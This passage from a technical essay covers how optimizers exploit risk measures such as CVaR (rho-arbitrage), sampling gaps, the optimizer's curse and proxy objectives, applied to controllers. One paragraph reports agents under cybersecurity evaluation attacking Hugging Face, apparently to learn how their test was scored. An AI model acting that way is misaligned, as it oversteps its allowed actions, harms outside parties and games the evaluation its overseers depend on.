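The agent's displeasure therefore grows more slowly than the loss. Such agents are *tail-risk-seeking*, meaning that among gambles with the same expected loss, they prefer those with a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

Armstrong and Brigo prove that in many complete markets a CVaR limit has no effect on the highest expected utility such an agent can reach. Their proof uses a position with only two payoffs. Suppose it gains $g$ in most cases and loses $\ell$ with probability $p$, where $p$ is smaller than α. Its CVaR is zero if

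$$\ell=g\left(\frac{\alpha}{p}-1\right).$$

As $p$ falls, the permitted loss grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, but the agent's average displeasure is at most $c\,(g\alpha)^{\eta}p^{1-\eta}$, which shrinks to zero. The next table uses a gain of 100, α = 0.01 and a displeasure equal to the square root of the loss. The last column gives the average squared loss, a measure that someone who fears large losses might use.

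| Probability of loss | Size of loss | CVaR | Agent's average displeasure | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 0.01 | 9,801 |
| 1 in 1 million | 999,900 | 0 | 0.001 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | 0 | 0.0001 | about 100 million |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it, and CVaR is the same for all three. Only the last column shows that the positions get worse for whoever has to pay. Lowering α does not solve the problem if the agent can find even rarer losses.

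### ρ-arbitrage

An agent can enlarge one of these positions without limit only if it needs no money to buy it. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) defines a *ρ-arbitrage* as a position that has a zero or negative price, has zero or negative risk under the measure ρ, and has some chance of a gain. A true arbitrage also has no chance of a loss. Economists usually assume that true arbitrage is absent, because traders would quickly exploit it, but a ρ-arbitrage can involve a real and very large risk.

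Suppose an agent already holds a position with payoff $Y$ and adds $\lambda$ units of a ρ-arbitrage $X$. For any coherent risk measure,

$$\rho(Y+\lambda X)\;\le\;\rho(Y)+\lambda\,\rho(X)\;\le\;\rho(Y).$$

The first step uses subadditivity (combining two positions cannot create extra risk) and *positive homogeneity* (multiplying a position by λ multiplies its risk by λ). The second step holds because ρ(X) is not positive. Neither the agent's measured risk nor the cost rises. If the agent has limited liability and counts only gains, the expected benefit grows without bound as λ rises.

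Armstrong and Brigo call a limit *ineffective* if an agent who counts only gains can reach any level of expected benefit under it, whatever the agent's budget. They prove that a limit on a coherent risk measure is ineffective exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. Tightening the limit makes no difference, because the inequality above holds for every limit. Even a heavily indebted trader could pay off the debt and still take an unlimited position.

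### Prices that make CVaR void

In a complete market, whether a ρ-arbitrage exists for CVaR depends on the ratio of a state's price to its probability. Ignoring interest, a position that gains 1 or loses 99 costs $(1-q)-99q=1-100q$, where $q$ is the price of one unit payable only in the bad state. For the position to cost nothing or less, $q$ must be at least 0.01. The bad state has a probability of 0.0001, so this minimum price is 100 times its probability, and 100 is $1/\alpha$.

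The same calculation works for any rare state. With probability $p$ and price $q$, the two-payoff position with zero CVaR costs

$$g\left(1-\frac{\alpha q}{p}\right),$$

which is zero or less exactly when $q/p\ge1/\alpha$. Armstrong and Brigo show that, in a complete market whose outcomes can be divided into arbitrarily small probabilities, this is the general condition. If $\mathbb Q$ is the distribution implied by prices and $P$ is the true distribution, a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR exists if and only if

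$$P\left(\frac{d\mathbb Q}{dP}\ge\frac1\alpha\right)>0.$$

The fraction is the density ratio between prices and probabilities. The number $1/\alpha$ is also the cap on the adversary's density ratio in the dual form of CVaR. If all the market's ratios stay clearly below this cap, the adversary can reproduce the market's prices and still make the distribution somewhat worse. Any position that costs nothing and has an uncertain payoff then has a positive CVaR. If some ratio exceeds the cap, the market price of protection is higher than the risk CVaR assigns to it, and an agent can profit from selling that protection. Herdegen and Khan extend the condition to incomplete markets, where several price distributions may fit the same prices. CVaR then excludes ρ-arbitrage if the density ratio of at least one of these distributions stays below the cap by some margin.

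The Black-Scholes-Merton model, the standard model for pricing options, assumes that a share price follows a random walk with constant volatility. If the share's expected return differs from the riskless rate, the density ratio has no upper limit, so CVaR is ineffective at every α.

### How often do such positions exist?

The answer is less alarming in a market where investors can buy shares with normally distributed returns but no options. A position with expected excess return μ and standard deviation σ then has a CVaR of

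$$\sigma\,E(\alpha)-\mu,$$

where $E(\alpha)$ is the CVaR of a standard normal variable. A ρ-arbitrage exists only if the *Sharpe ratio* μ/σ, a common measure of return per unit of risk, reaches $E(\alpha)$. At α = 0.01 this requires a ratio of 2.665, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic for investments lasting a year or less. Herdegen and Khan turn the question round: if the highest available Sharpe ratio is 2.5, CVaR stops working once α reaches about 1.6 per cent. The banking rules known as Basel III use 2.5 per cent, where a ratio of about 2.34 is enough.

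Above the threshold, the problem becomes what Herdegen and Khan call *strong* ρ-arbitrage. The investor can raise expected return without limit while measured risk falls without limit, so the largest positions look the safest.

Armstrong and Brigo also looked for ρ-arbitrage at real prices. They used the quoted buying and selling prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for each day of the week beginning 10 February 2014. All the options expired on 22 March. Given a probability model of the index on that date, a computer can find the free portfolio with the lowest CVaR, then search for the lowest α at which that minimum is negative.

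They tried two probability models. The first was a GARCH model, in which volatility changes over time, fitted to past returns. They simulated a million returns from it and repeated the calculation once to check the effect of chance. The lowest levels ranged from below 0.01 per cent to 0.39 per cent. The second was a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to the option prices, and its lowest level was below 0.01 per cent on all five days. Under either model, a CVaR limit at 1 per cent would have been ineffective throughout the week.

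The result depends on the model and the method of calculation. On 10 February, one run of the GARCH simulation gave a level below 0.01 per cent and the other gave 0.19 per cent, and a finite sample can make a position look safer than it is. The mixture model avoids this error because it needs no simulation. But Armstrong and Brigo used it to see whether ρ-arbitrage would persist when the assumed probabilities were very close to the market's own, not as a realistic forecast of returns. The test therefore shows that CVaR can be ineffective with real prices and plausible models, but it doesn't establish that CVaR was ineffective under the true distribution of the index.

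### Can a different coherent measure avoid the problem?

Herdegen and Khan prove that switching to another positively homogeneous risk measure does not solve the problem in general. Unless the measure is as conservative as the worst case, there is a market that has strong ρ-arbitrage but no true arbitrage.

The plant controller can illustrate the proof. Suppose the model now includes the leak at its true rate, and each run under policy B earns 5,000. Subtracting these earnings lowers the policy's CVaR at α = 0.05 from about 4,005 to about −995. Any earnings between the original CVaR and the largest possible loss would also make the measured risk negative while leaving a loss possible. A plant 1,000 times larger, with a leak 1,000 times worse, would have a measured risk of about −995,000 and could lose 95 million. The same construction works for any other risk measure that assigns this loss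 a value below its maximum.

An optimizer cannot shift losses to where the worst-case measure gives them too little weight, because that measure equals the largest loss with positive probability. But *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2022) calls a worst-case approach infeasible in practice and concludes that effective limits need measures without positive homogeneity.

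The theorem shows that a CVaR limit can fail in some market, but not that every CVaR limit is useless. With normal returns and ordinary Sharpe ratios, CVaR does limit the size of a position. The same limit may work in one market and fail in another, which is a problem for regulators because they usually set limits without first checking for ρ-arbitrage.

### Limits that grow faster than the position

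One alternative is to penalise large losses more than in proportion to their size. Armstrong and Brigo consider a risk manager with a concave utility function $u_R$ and require the agent's position to satisfy

$$E[u_R(X)]\ge L,\qquad\text{where }\ \frac{u_R(-\lambda)}{\lambda}\to-\infty\ \text{ as }\lambda\to\infty.$$

A risk manager can set a minimum expected utility, using, for example, a utility of zero for gains and minus the square of the loss for losses. In a market with finitely many assets, each with a single price for buying and selling, this limit is ineffective only if the market contains a true arbitrage. As an agent enlarges a ρ-arbitrage that can lose money, the risk manager's expected utility falls without bound.

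Suppose the average squared loss must not exceed 1 million. The position that gains 1 or loses 99 then reaches the limit at a scale of about 1,010, where it can lose 100,000. CVaR allowed it at every scale. The squared penalty still permits larger losses if they are rarer, but the permitted loss grows more slowly than the probability falls. When the probability falls a hundredfold, to one in a million, the largest permitted loss grows tenfold, to 1 million.

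In a complete market, an agent can also move the loss to ever rarer states, so the penalty must grow fast enough to prevent this. Suppose it is the loss raised to the power γ, with an average of at most $K$. In a state with probability $p$ and density ratio $r$, the largest permitted loss is $(K/p)^{1/\gamma}$, and the agent earns

$$r\,p\left(\frac{K}{p}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

by accepting it. If γ = 1, this equals $rK$ and grows without limit when density ratios do. If γ = 2, it equals $r\sqrt{pK}$, which stays bounded if the states become rare quickly enough. Armstrong and Brigo derive the exact condition in their earlier paper: for an investor whose demand for gains is hard to satisfy, the limit binds exactly when the average of $r^{\gamma/(\gamma-1)}$ is finite. In the Black–Scholes model this holds for every γ above 1, so even a mildly steep penalty is enough. Expected utility still depends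 on the model's probabilities, so it does not help with outcomes to which the model gives no weight.

*Convex* risk measures offer a related solution. They keep the principle that diversification should not increase risk but allow risk to grow faster than the position. Herdegen and Khan show that a weaker property, *star-shapedness*, is enough for much of their theory: a position multiplied by λ ≥ 1 must have at least λ times the risk. To exclude strong ρ-arbitrage in every market without true arbitrage, the measure must also satisfy

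$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\rho(tX)}{t}=\text{the worst-case loss of }X.$$

Such a measure can be only moderately cautious about small positions, but it must approach worst-case caution as the positions grow. Herdegen and Khan propose one called Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which they say is no harder to compute than CVaR.

The entropic risk measure, $\frac1\theta\ln E[e^{\theta Z}]$, is a familiar measure with this limiting behaviour, at least for bounded losses. With θ = 0.001, it gives the position that gains 1 or loses 99 a positive risk once the scale exceeds about 65. With θ ten times smaller, the threshold is ten times higher. The designer therefore has to decide how large a loss is intolerable in absolute terms, which positive homogeneity had made unnecessary. That requirement seems reasonable, because a limit on catastrophes must refer to their size in some way. Armstrong and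 Brigo likewise argue that regulators should impose stricter limits on institutions as they grow.

### When VaR and CVaR limits do restrain risk-takers

The theorem about tail-risk-seeking agents allows losses to grow without bound. But *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) studies a firm whose wealth cannot fall below zero and which maximises the expected utility of what is left after it pays its creditors. Without a risk limit, the firm accepts zero wealth in the worst states in return for more wealth in good ones. A sufficiently strict VaR limit reduces the probability of default to α.

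A limit on expected shortfall, weighted by state prices as Basak and Shapiro proposed, leads to the same strategy as the VaR limit. Both limits make default rarer, but the firm still has zero wealth when it defaults, so creditors get nothing. A regulator who mainly wants fewer defaults would count this as a success, but creditors who care about how much they recover would benefit less.

Frequent checks can also help. The earlier results assume that the limit applies only to the final payoff, but banks usually monitor a trader's positions at least daily. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) models a risk manager who checks continuously. At each moment, the manager projects the portfolio's loss over a short period, assuming that the trader's holdings stay fixed. If the trader can trade only the underlying share and the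 share's Sharpe ratio is not too high, these checks cap the size of the position.

With zero interest, the condition for CVaR is that the Sharpe ratio over the checking period is below the same $E(\alpha)$ as before. For α = 0.01 and checks every trading day, this threshold corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 42, far above any realistic value. A tail-risk-seeking trader then cannot build the extreme payoff through ordinary share trading, because the necessary trades would break the CVaR limit along the way. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that CVaR becomes ineffective again if the trader can trade derivatives. The trader can hold a short-lived option with a tiny chance of an enormous loss, replace it continuously, and satisfy the limit at every check. Monitoring therefore helps only if the available actions offer no way to fit the rare loss into a single step.

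In practice, the unlimited positions in these results are impossible, because markets have finite quantities and large orders move prices against the buyer. Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that their market is idealised in this respect. These limits stop a ρ-arbitrage from growing forever, but only at the size where the market runs out. If an agent can hold at most 1,000 units of the position that gains 1 or loses 99, it can still lose 99,000, and using CVaR does nothing to limit that loss.

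### From traders to controllers

None of these papers studies an autonomous controller, so applying their results to one is an inference. A controller's objective can resemble limited liability. For example, the designer may clip every loss above some figure to keep training stable. An episode may also end at failure, as in the grid simulation by Chow and colleagues. If further damage after the failure adds nothing to the penalty, the objective gives the controller no reason to prefer a small accident to a large one.

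Suppose the designer caps the penalty in the objective at 500 but applies a CVaR limit of 10 to the true, uncapped loss, with α = 0.05. An accident with a loss of 500 and a probability of 1 in 1,000 just meets the limit, and so does an accident with a loss of 500,000 and a probability of one in a million. The true expected loss is 0.5 in both cases. The capped objective counts 0.5 for the smaller accident and only 0.0005 for the larger one, so between two policies that otherwise perform equally well, the optimizer will choose the one that risks the larger accident. If the designer applied CVaR to the capped loss as well, that policy would score better on both the objective and CVaR.

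An optimizer can enlarge a position indefinitely only if gains also offset losses in the total that CVaR measures. If losses are never negative, enlarging a risky policy raises its CVaR until it reaches the limit on CVaR. If the designer applies CVaR to a total that includes earnings or rewards for progress, a policy can have zero or negative CVaR even though it could cause a catastrophe. A company could then enlarge the position by putting the same software in more vehicles, if one fault could make them all fail together.

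How far an optimizer can shift losses in this way depends on the actions available to the controller. A trader in a complete market can buy almost any pattern of gains and losses, but a controller for a water tank has only a few valves and pumps, and may have no action that replaces frequent small overflows with a rare collapse. The concern is greater for systems with many possible actions, because at least one of them is more likely to make such an exchange possible.

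## How does optimization exploit gaps in the data and the model?

A ρ-arbitrage can exist even if the investor knows the true probabilities. If the investor has only a sample of past returns, a position can also look risk-free in the sample even if the market offers no such position. A flawed model of a plant or a robot can mislead in the same way. An optimizer compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, so an error that raises a candidate's score makes the optimizer more likely to choose it.

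### Assets that win in every observation

Suppose an investor has capital of 100 and two months of data on two assets. Asset 1 gained 3 per cent in the first month and 1 per cent in the second. Asset 2 gained 2 per cent and then lost 1 per cent. The investor may sell an asset short (borrow it, sell it and buy it back later), so a holding can be negative as long as the two add up to 100. In the third month, which the investor has not yet seen, asset 1 loses 2 per cent and asset 2 gains 1 per cent.

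| Holding of asset 1 | Holding of asset 2 | Gain, month 1 | Gain, month 2 | Gain, month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 1,100 | −1,000 | 13 | 21 | −32 |
| 10,100 | −10,000 | 103 | 201 | −302 |

With two observations and α at or below one half, the sample CVaR is the larger of the two losses. If gains count as negative losses, it is −1 in the first row, −13 in the second and −103 in the third. Larger positions always look safer, so no position minimises the CVaR. The position in the third row loses three times the investor's capital if the pattern in the data fails to repeat.

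Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008) prove in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* that every coherent risk measure has this weakness. Suppose portfolio $u$ outperformed portfolio $v$ by at least $m>0$ in every observation. Buying $u$ and selling $v$ short costs nothing and would have gained at least $m$ every time, so monotonicity and translation invariance give this position a measured risk of at most $-m$. By the same inequality as for ρ-arbitrage, adding $a$ units of it to any portfolio lowers the portfolio's measured risk by at least $am$. Increasing $a$ always lowers the risk further, so the minimisation has no solution.

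The proof covers the worst-case measure. When this measure is computed from a sample, it depends only on the largest loss observed, so it stops protecting against ρ-arbitrage once the investor uses the empirical distribution instead of the true one.

For this measure, the minimisation fails exactly when some portfolio dominates another in the sample. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits give the probability that a solution exists with $N$ assets and $T\ge N$ observations:

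$$p(N,T)=\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=N-1}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}.$$

With $N$ assets and $T$ observations, the probability that a solution exists equals the probability of at least $N-1$ heads in $T-1$ tosses of a fair coin. The formula holds for returns with an *elliptical* distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution and many with heavier tails. For ten assets, a solution exists in about 3 per cent of samples with 12 observations, 21 per cent with 15, 68 per cent with 20 and 99 per cent with 30.

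### How much data a CVaR optimizer needs

The change from having no solution to having one becomes sharper with more assets. If $N$ and $T$ both grow while their ratio stays fixed, the probability of a solution tends to one when $N/T$ is below 1/2 and to zero when it is above. Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard derived the corresponding threshold for CVaR with normally distributed returns in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*. The threshold is 0.4945 at α = 0.2, and 1/2 is a good approximation for α of about 0.1 or less.

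The threshold falls towards zero as α rises towards one, even though a larger α uses more of the data. At α = 1, CVaR is the average loss, and one asset will almost always have a higher average return in the sample than another. The investor can then buy the first and sell the second without limit. A smaller α makes such chance advantages rarer, because the position has to do well in the worst cases too.

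Minimising variance requires only that $T$ exceed $N$. Variance cannot fall below zero, and it treats unexpected gains as risk. In the two-asset example, the gap between the two sampled gains widens from 2 to 8 to 98 as the position grows, so the sample variance rises and the investor has no reason to enlarge the position further. CVaR counts gains as a reduction in risk, a property that made it attractive as a measure of losses.

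A solution may exist and still be poor. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated how far the chosen portfolio's true CVaR exceeds that of the best portfolio. The table shows how many observations per asset are needed to keep this excess to a given percentage.

| α | Excess of 5% | Excess of 10% | Excess of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
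| 0.1 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 47 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.025 | 72 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 83 | 40 | 12 |

At α = 0.025, the level in the Basel III rules, a portfolio of 100 shares needs 7,200 observations to keep the excess to 5 per cent. That is almost 29 years of daily data, during which many of the companies would have appeared, merged or disappeared. Fitting a normal distribution to the returns beforehand reduces the requirement from 72 observations per asset to 13, but the lower figure applies when returns are normal.

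These numbers are probably too low for real markets, because Caccioli and colleagues assumed independent, normally distributed returns and found larger errors when they simulated returns with heavier tails. Their derivation also uses a technique from statistical physics that hasn't been fully proved in this setting, although their simulations agreed with it throughout.

As $N/T$ approaches the threshold, the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio grows without limit, while the CVaR computed from the sample falls to zero. An investor who judges the portfolio on the data used to choose it will therefore be most confident when its true risk is highest.

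### What regularization repairs

In practice, the standard repair is *regularization*, which adds a penalty for extreme positions. Caccioli, Still and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Liquidation Strategies Regularize Portfolio Selection*, derive such a penalty from the way large sales push prices down. If selling an asset lowers its price in proportion to the amount sold, the loss on a portfolio with holdings $w$ and returns $x$ becomes

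$$Z=-\,w\cdot x+\eta\,\lVert w\rVert^{2},$$

where η measures the strength of the effect and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared holdings. The apparent gain from a dominating asset grows in proportion to the position, but the penalty grows with its square, so the best position is finite.

In the two-asset example, with holdings measured in units of 100 and η set to 0.05, the optimizer buys 550 of asset 1 and sells 450 of asset 2. In the third month this position loses 15.5 before the price effect, far less than 302, but a portfolio of asset 1 alone would have lost only 2. The penalty limits the size of the mistake, but the optimizer still bets on the asset that happened to win. Caccioli, Still and colleagues also find that the penalty works less well the further the risk measure lies in the tail, where a designer worried about catastrophes would put it.

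Banning short sales also keeps positions finite. The optimizer then puts the maximum allowed amount into whichever asset dominated the sample, and may choose a different asset when new data arrive. Ciliberti and colleagues expect large fluctuations and many holdings at the limits of the permitted range.

The scenario approach still gives a guarantee in this case. Choosing $N$ nonnegative holdings with a fixed total to minimise the largest sampled loss is a convex problem with $N$ free variables, counting the largest loss as one. If the observations are independent and come from one distribution, the average probability that the next loss exceeds the largest sampled loss is therefore at most $N/(T+1)$. With 100 assets and 3,500 observations, that is less than 3 per cent, but as before, the guarantee does not limit how much larger the next loss can be.

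As with ρ-arbitrage, applying these results to controllers is an inference. Most controllers have bounded actions, so this kind of mistake would look more like the portfolio without short sales, with the controller relying as heavily as it can on whatever worked in its training data.

### The optimizer's curse

Neither coherent measures nor short sales are needed for selection to produce misleading scores. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the chosen option will on average be worse than its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose option $i$ has a true expected loss $L_i$ and an estimated one $\hat L_i$. Let $i$ be the option with the lowest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

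$$L_i-\hat L_i\;\ge\;L_j-\hat L_j,$$

because $L_i\ge L_j$ and $\hat L_i\le\hat L_j$. The estimate for $j$ is unbiased, so the right-hand side is zero on average, and the left-hand side, the disappointment, is at least zero on average. Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of the errors or on their independence.

The size of the effect depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart and whose estimates had independent normal errors. The table gives distance and disappointment in standard deviations of the error.

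| Distance between true values | Average disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The figures for disappointment come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper considerably understated the curse because of a simulation error, giving 0.22 and 0.05 for distances of 1 and 2. The curse also grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the average disappointment is about 2 standard deviations with 30 options and 3.2 with 1,000.

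In the plant example, suppose the engineer tests 20 versions of policy B for 1,000 real runs each, and every version leaks in one run out of 500 on average. Any one version has a 13.5 per cent chance of having no leaks in its test runs, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is about 94 per cent. A single leak raises the sample CVaR at α = 0.05 to at least 2,000, so the version with the lowest sample CVaR will almost always be one that happened not to leak during testing.

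The rule of three gives a limit of 0.003 for a version chosen before the test, but not for the winner. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence in all 20 limits at once can allow each a 1 in 400 chance of error, which raises the limit to about 0.006. With a million versions, the limit would still be only about 0.017, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of versions. Sampling error is therefore fairly easy to correct, provided that the engineer knows how many versions the optimizer compared and tests each one in the real plant.

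*The optimizer's curse* recommends a Bayesian correction. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values and moves each estimate towards its mean. If the true values and the errors are both normal, with standard deviations τ and σ, the adjusted estimate is

$$\text{prior mean}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\big(\text{estimate}-\text{prior mean}\big).$$

With τ equal to σ, this halves each estimate's distance from the prior mean. If the prior and the error model are right, the adjusted estimates are correct on average even for the chosen option, because they already account for all the data. But an engineer who has left a part out of the plant model has usually left it out of the error model too. More simulated runs reduce σ, so the correction shrinks towards zero while the omission stays the same size.

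### Optima at the edge of the model

Another reason to distrust an optimum, according to Dietterich, is that it often lies on the boundary of the feasible region, where the model is most likely to be wrong. The feasible region is the set of choices that satisfy all the constraints. In linear programming, where the objective and the constraints are all linear, any problem that has an optimum and at least one constraint has an optimum on the boundary. If moving in some direction improves the objective, the optimizer keeps moving until a constraint stops it.

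Suppose a stormwater model estimates that the highest safe water level is 5 metres, and storing more water is always useful. The optimal policy fills the tank to exactly 5 metres. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the policy has a 50% chance of being unsafe. A policy that stopped at 4 metres would be unsafe only if the estimate were more than a metre too high. More constraints make the problem worse. If the optimal policy goes exactly to ten estimated limits, each with an independent error of this kind, the chance that it stays within all ten true limits is 1 in 1,024.

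Dietterich's remark is a general observation, and he does not measure how often it is true. It is most convincing when nobody has experience beyond the limit, as when operators have always kept the tank below 4 metres and so have no records of what happens at 5. It is less convincing for a limit that has been thoroughly tested, such as the rated load of a crane, or one that exists only by convention, such as a speed limit. A designer can also tighten a constraint by a safety margin, but this only helps with constraints that are in the model.

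### When high scores indicate a hidden hazard

A candidate with an unmodelled hazard may be rare among all possible policies and common among those with the best scores. Suppose that one policy in 100 uses such a hazard. The modelled scores of ordinary policies, where higher is better, follow a standard normal distribution. Using the hazard raises the average score to 1 and leaves the spread unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a policy with score $s$ is hazardous are

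$$\frac{P(\text{hazardous}\mid s)}{P(\text{safe}\mid s)}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{e^{-(s-1)^2/2}}{e^{-s^2/2}}=\frac{1}{99}\,e^{\,s-1/2}.$$

The probability is 0.6 per cent at a score of 0, 11 per cent at 3 and 48 per cent at 5. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

An optimizer that compares more policies will find higher scores. If it draws policies independently and keeps the highest-scoring one, the probability that this policy is hazardous rises with the number of policies drawn.

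| Policies compared | Probability that the best one is hazardous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 48% |

The model, the hazard and its frequency are the same in every row. So a designer who checks a few randomly chosen policies and finds them safe has learned little about the policy a long search will return. Some researchers therefore propose limiting how strongly a system optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works on this approach.

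The effect occurs only if hazardous policies are more common among high-scoring policies. If hazardous policies had the same distribution of scores as the others, the probability that a policy is hazardous would stay at 1 per cent at every score, however many policies the optimizer compared. If the hazard lowered the average score to −1, selection would reduce the risk, and a policy with a score of 3 would be hazardous only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But a hazard can produce the effect without raising the average score if it makes the model's predictions more erratic. If it left the average at 0 but increased the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, the probability would be 8 per cent at a score of 3 and 87 per cent at 5.

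The correlation depends on what the model leaves out. It will usually be positive if the model includes a shortcut's benefit but omits its harm, as with Policy B, whose leak carries no penalty in the model. A fault that every policy triggers equally often, such as an earthquake that breaks the plant, gives no policy an advantage. Because the example's numbers are invented, they illustrate how selection works but don't measure how often real optimizers find such hazards.

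In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The test's designers had not provided for this harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the number of agents involved at roughly 700 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to METR, the main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

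### Features left out of the objective

The correlation in the selection example has to be assumed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives a similar effect from competition for resources. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only $J<L$ of them. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Possible states $s$ satisfy $C(s)\le0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so each attribute uses up some of a common resource. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The robot moves through possible states and eventually raises its objective, the *proxy*, as far as possible.

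If the state settles down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of them further, use the freed resources for an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Whether this result leaves the person worse off depends on the starting point. In an example about recommending online content, utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the first two and no attribute can fall below zero. The robot ends with 7.07 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1, whereas the best possible total is 20. The person loses if the values started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which add up to 16, but gains if they started at 0, 0, 0 and 10, which add up to 10.

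Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when the loss can be made as large as one likes. Its condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if the following is true for every level $u$, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its $J$ attributes, and every omitted attribute: if that attribute can fall low enough, full optimization of the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below. The result does not depend on the algorithm that the robot uses.

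A small example shows how this works. Suppose a plant divides a fixed budget between production $x$ and upkeep $y$, with $x+y\le0$, where zero stands for the normal level of each. Utility is

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y},$$

so each further unit of either is worth less than the one before. The proxy is production alone, and the plant starts with too little of it.

| Production | Upkeep | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
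| −1 | 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | −148.4 |

Raising production helps the owner at first but does harm after the second row, while the proxy keeps improving at the same rate. An owner who checked the robot only during the early improvement would have good evidence that the proxy works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same pattern for the content example, where utility rises at first and later falls below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

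This outcome depends on the theorem's assumptions. If upkeep cannot fall below −1, the process stops in the third row, and the owner is no worse off than at the start. If utility were $x+y$, moving the budget from upkeep to production would never change it. The set of acceptable states would then extend without limit, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes completely, whereas a controller with weak actuators or a short training run may stop while the proxy is still useful.

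The requirement that all attributes share a resource plays the same role as the correlation in the selection example. If reducing upkeep freed nothing that production could use, the robot would gain nothing by reducing it. Many safety features compete with performance in this way because they use time, money or energy, or add weight. This mechanism does not threaten an omitted attribute that can be maintained without the shared resource.

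The theorem involves no probabilities. When the outcome is certain, the CVaR of a loss equals the loss, so replacing the proxy with its CVaR changes nothing. When outcomes are uncertain, a designer could limit the CVaR of lost production at any α, and the robot could still meet that limit by taking from upkeep.

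## Does expected utility, or an added "something else" outcome, escape the limit?

Economists usually recommend choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Within a correct model, this rule can restrain an agent that CVaR does not, because the penalty can grow faster than the loss. But it uses the same inputs as the other criteria:

$$E_P[u]=\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}P(\omega)\,u(-Z(\omega)),$$

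where the utility function $u$ gives lower values to larger losses. As with CVaR, an unmodelled outcome therefore adds nothing to the total, however terrible it would be.

The plant model gives policy A an expected loss of 0.5 and policy B 0.24, so an engineer who minimises expected loss picks B, although B's true expected loss is 200.24. A more cautious utility function would not change the choice. In the model, B is never more likely than A to exceed any given loss, so every utility function that decreases as losses grow ranks B at least as high as A.

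### Small worlds

The standard justification for expected utility is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. An agent begins with a list of possible states of the world and a list of consequences. An act assigns one consequence to each state. If the agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution over the states. The states have to be detailed enough that an agent who knew the true state would know the consequence of every act.

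The theorem takes this list as given. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reports that critics have often attacked that assumption. But later theories of ambiguity, in which the agent is unsure of the probabilities, still start from a similar list.

Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a *small world*, as Binmore (2017) recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Savage explained the idea with two proverbs, which Binmore (2007) uses as a definition in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives an engineering example of each. Designing a can that uses as little tin as possible is a small-world problem, while designing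 an aircraft's flight control system is a large-world problem because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

Binmore concludes that decisions in large worlds need something other than Savage's theory. A defender of expected utility could reply that the engineer need not foresee every outcome, because adding the entry "something else" makes any list of outcomes complete. Economists who study *unawareness* have worked out what an agent could do with such an entry.

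### How an agent can represent its own unawareness

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence called "none of the above" to the known ones. A state specifies which consequence each act would have. If the acts are the plant's two policies and the known consequences are the three modelled losses (0, 8 and 10), there are nine states. Adding "none of the above" raises the number to 16, and in seven of these at least one policy leads to a consequence nobody has described.

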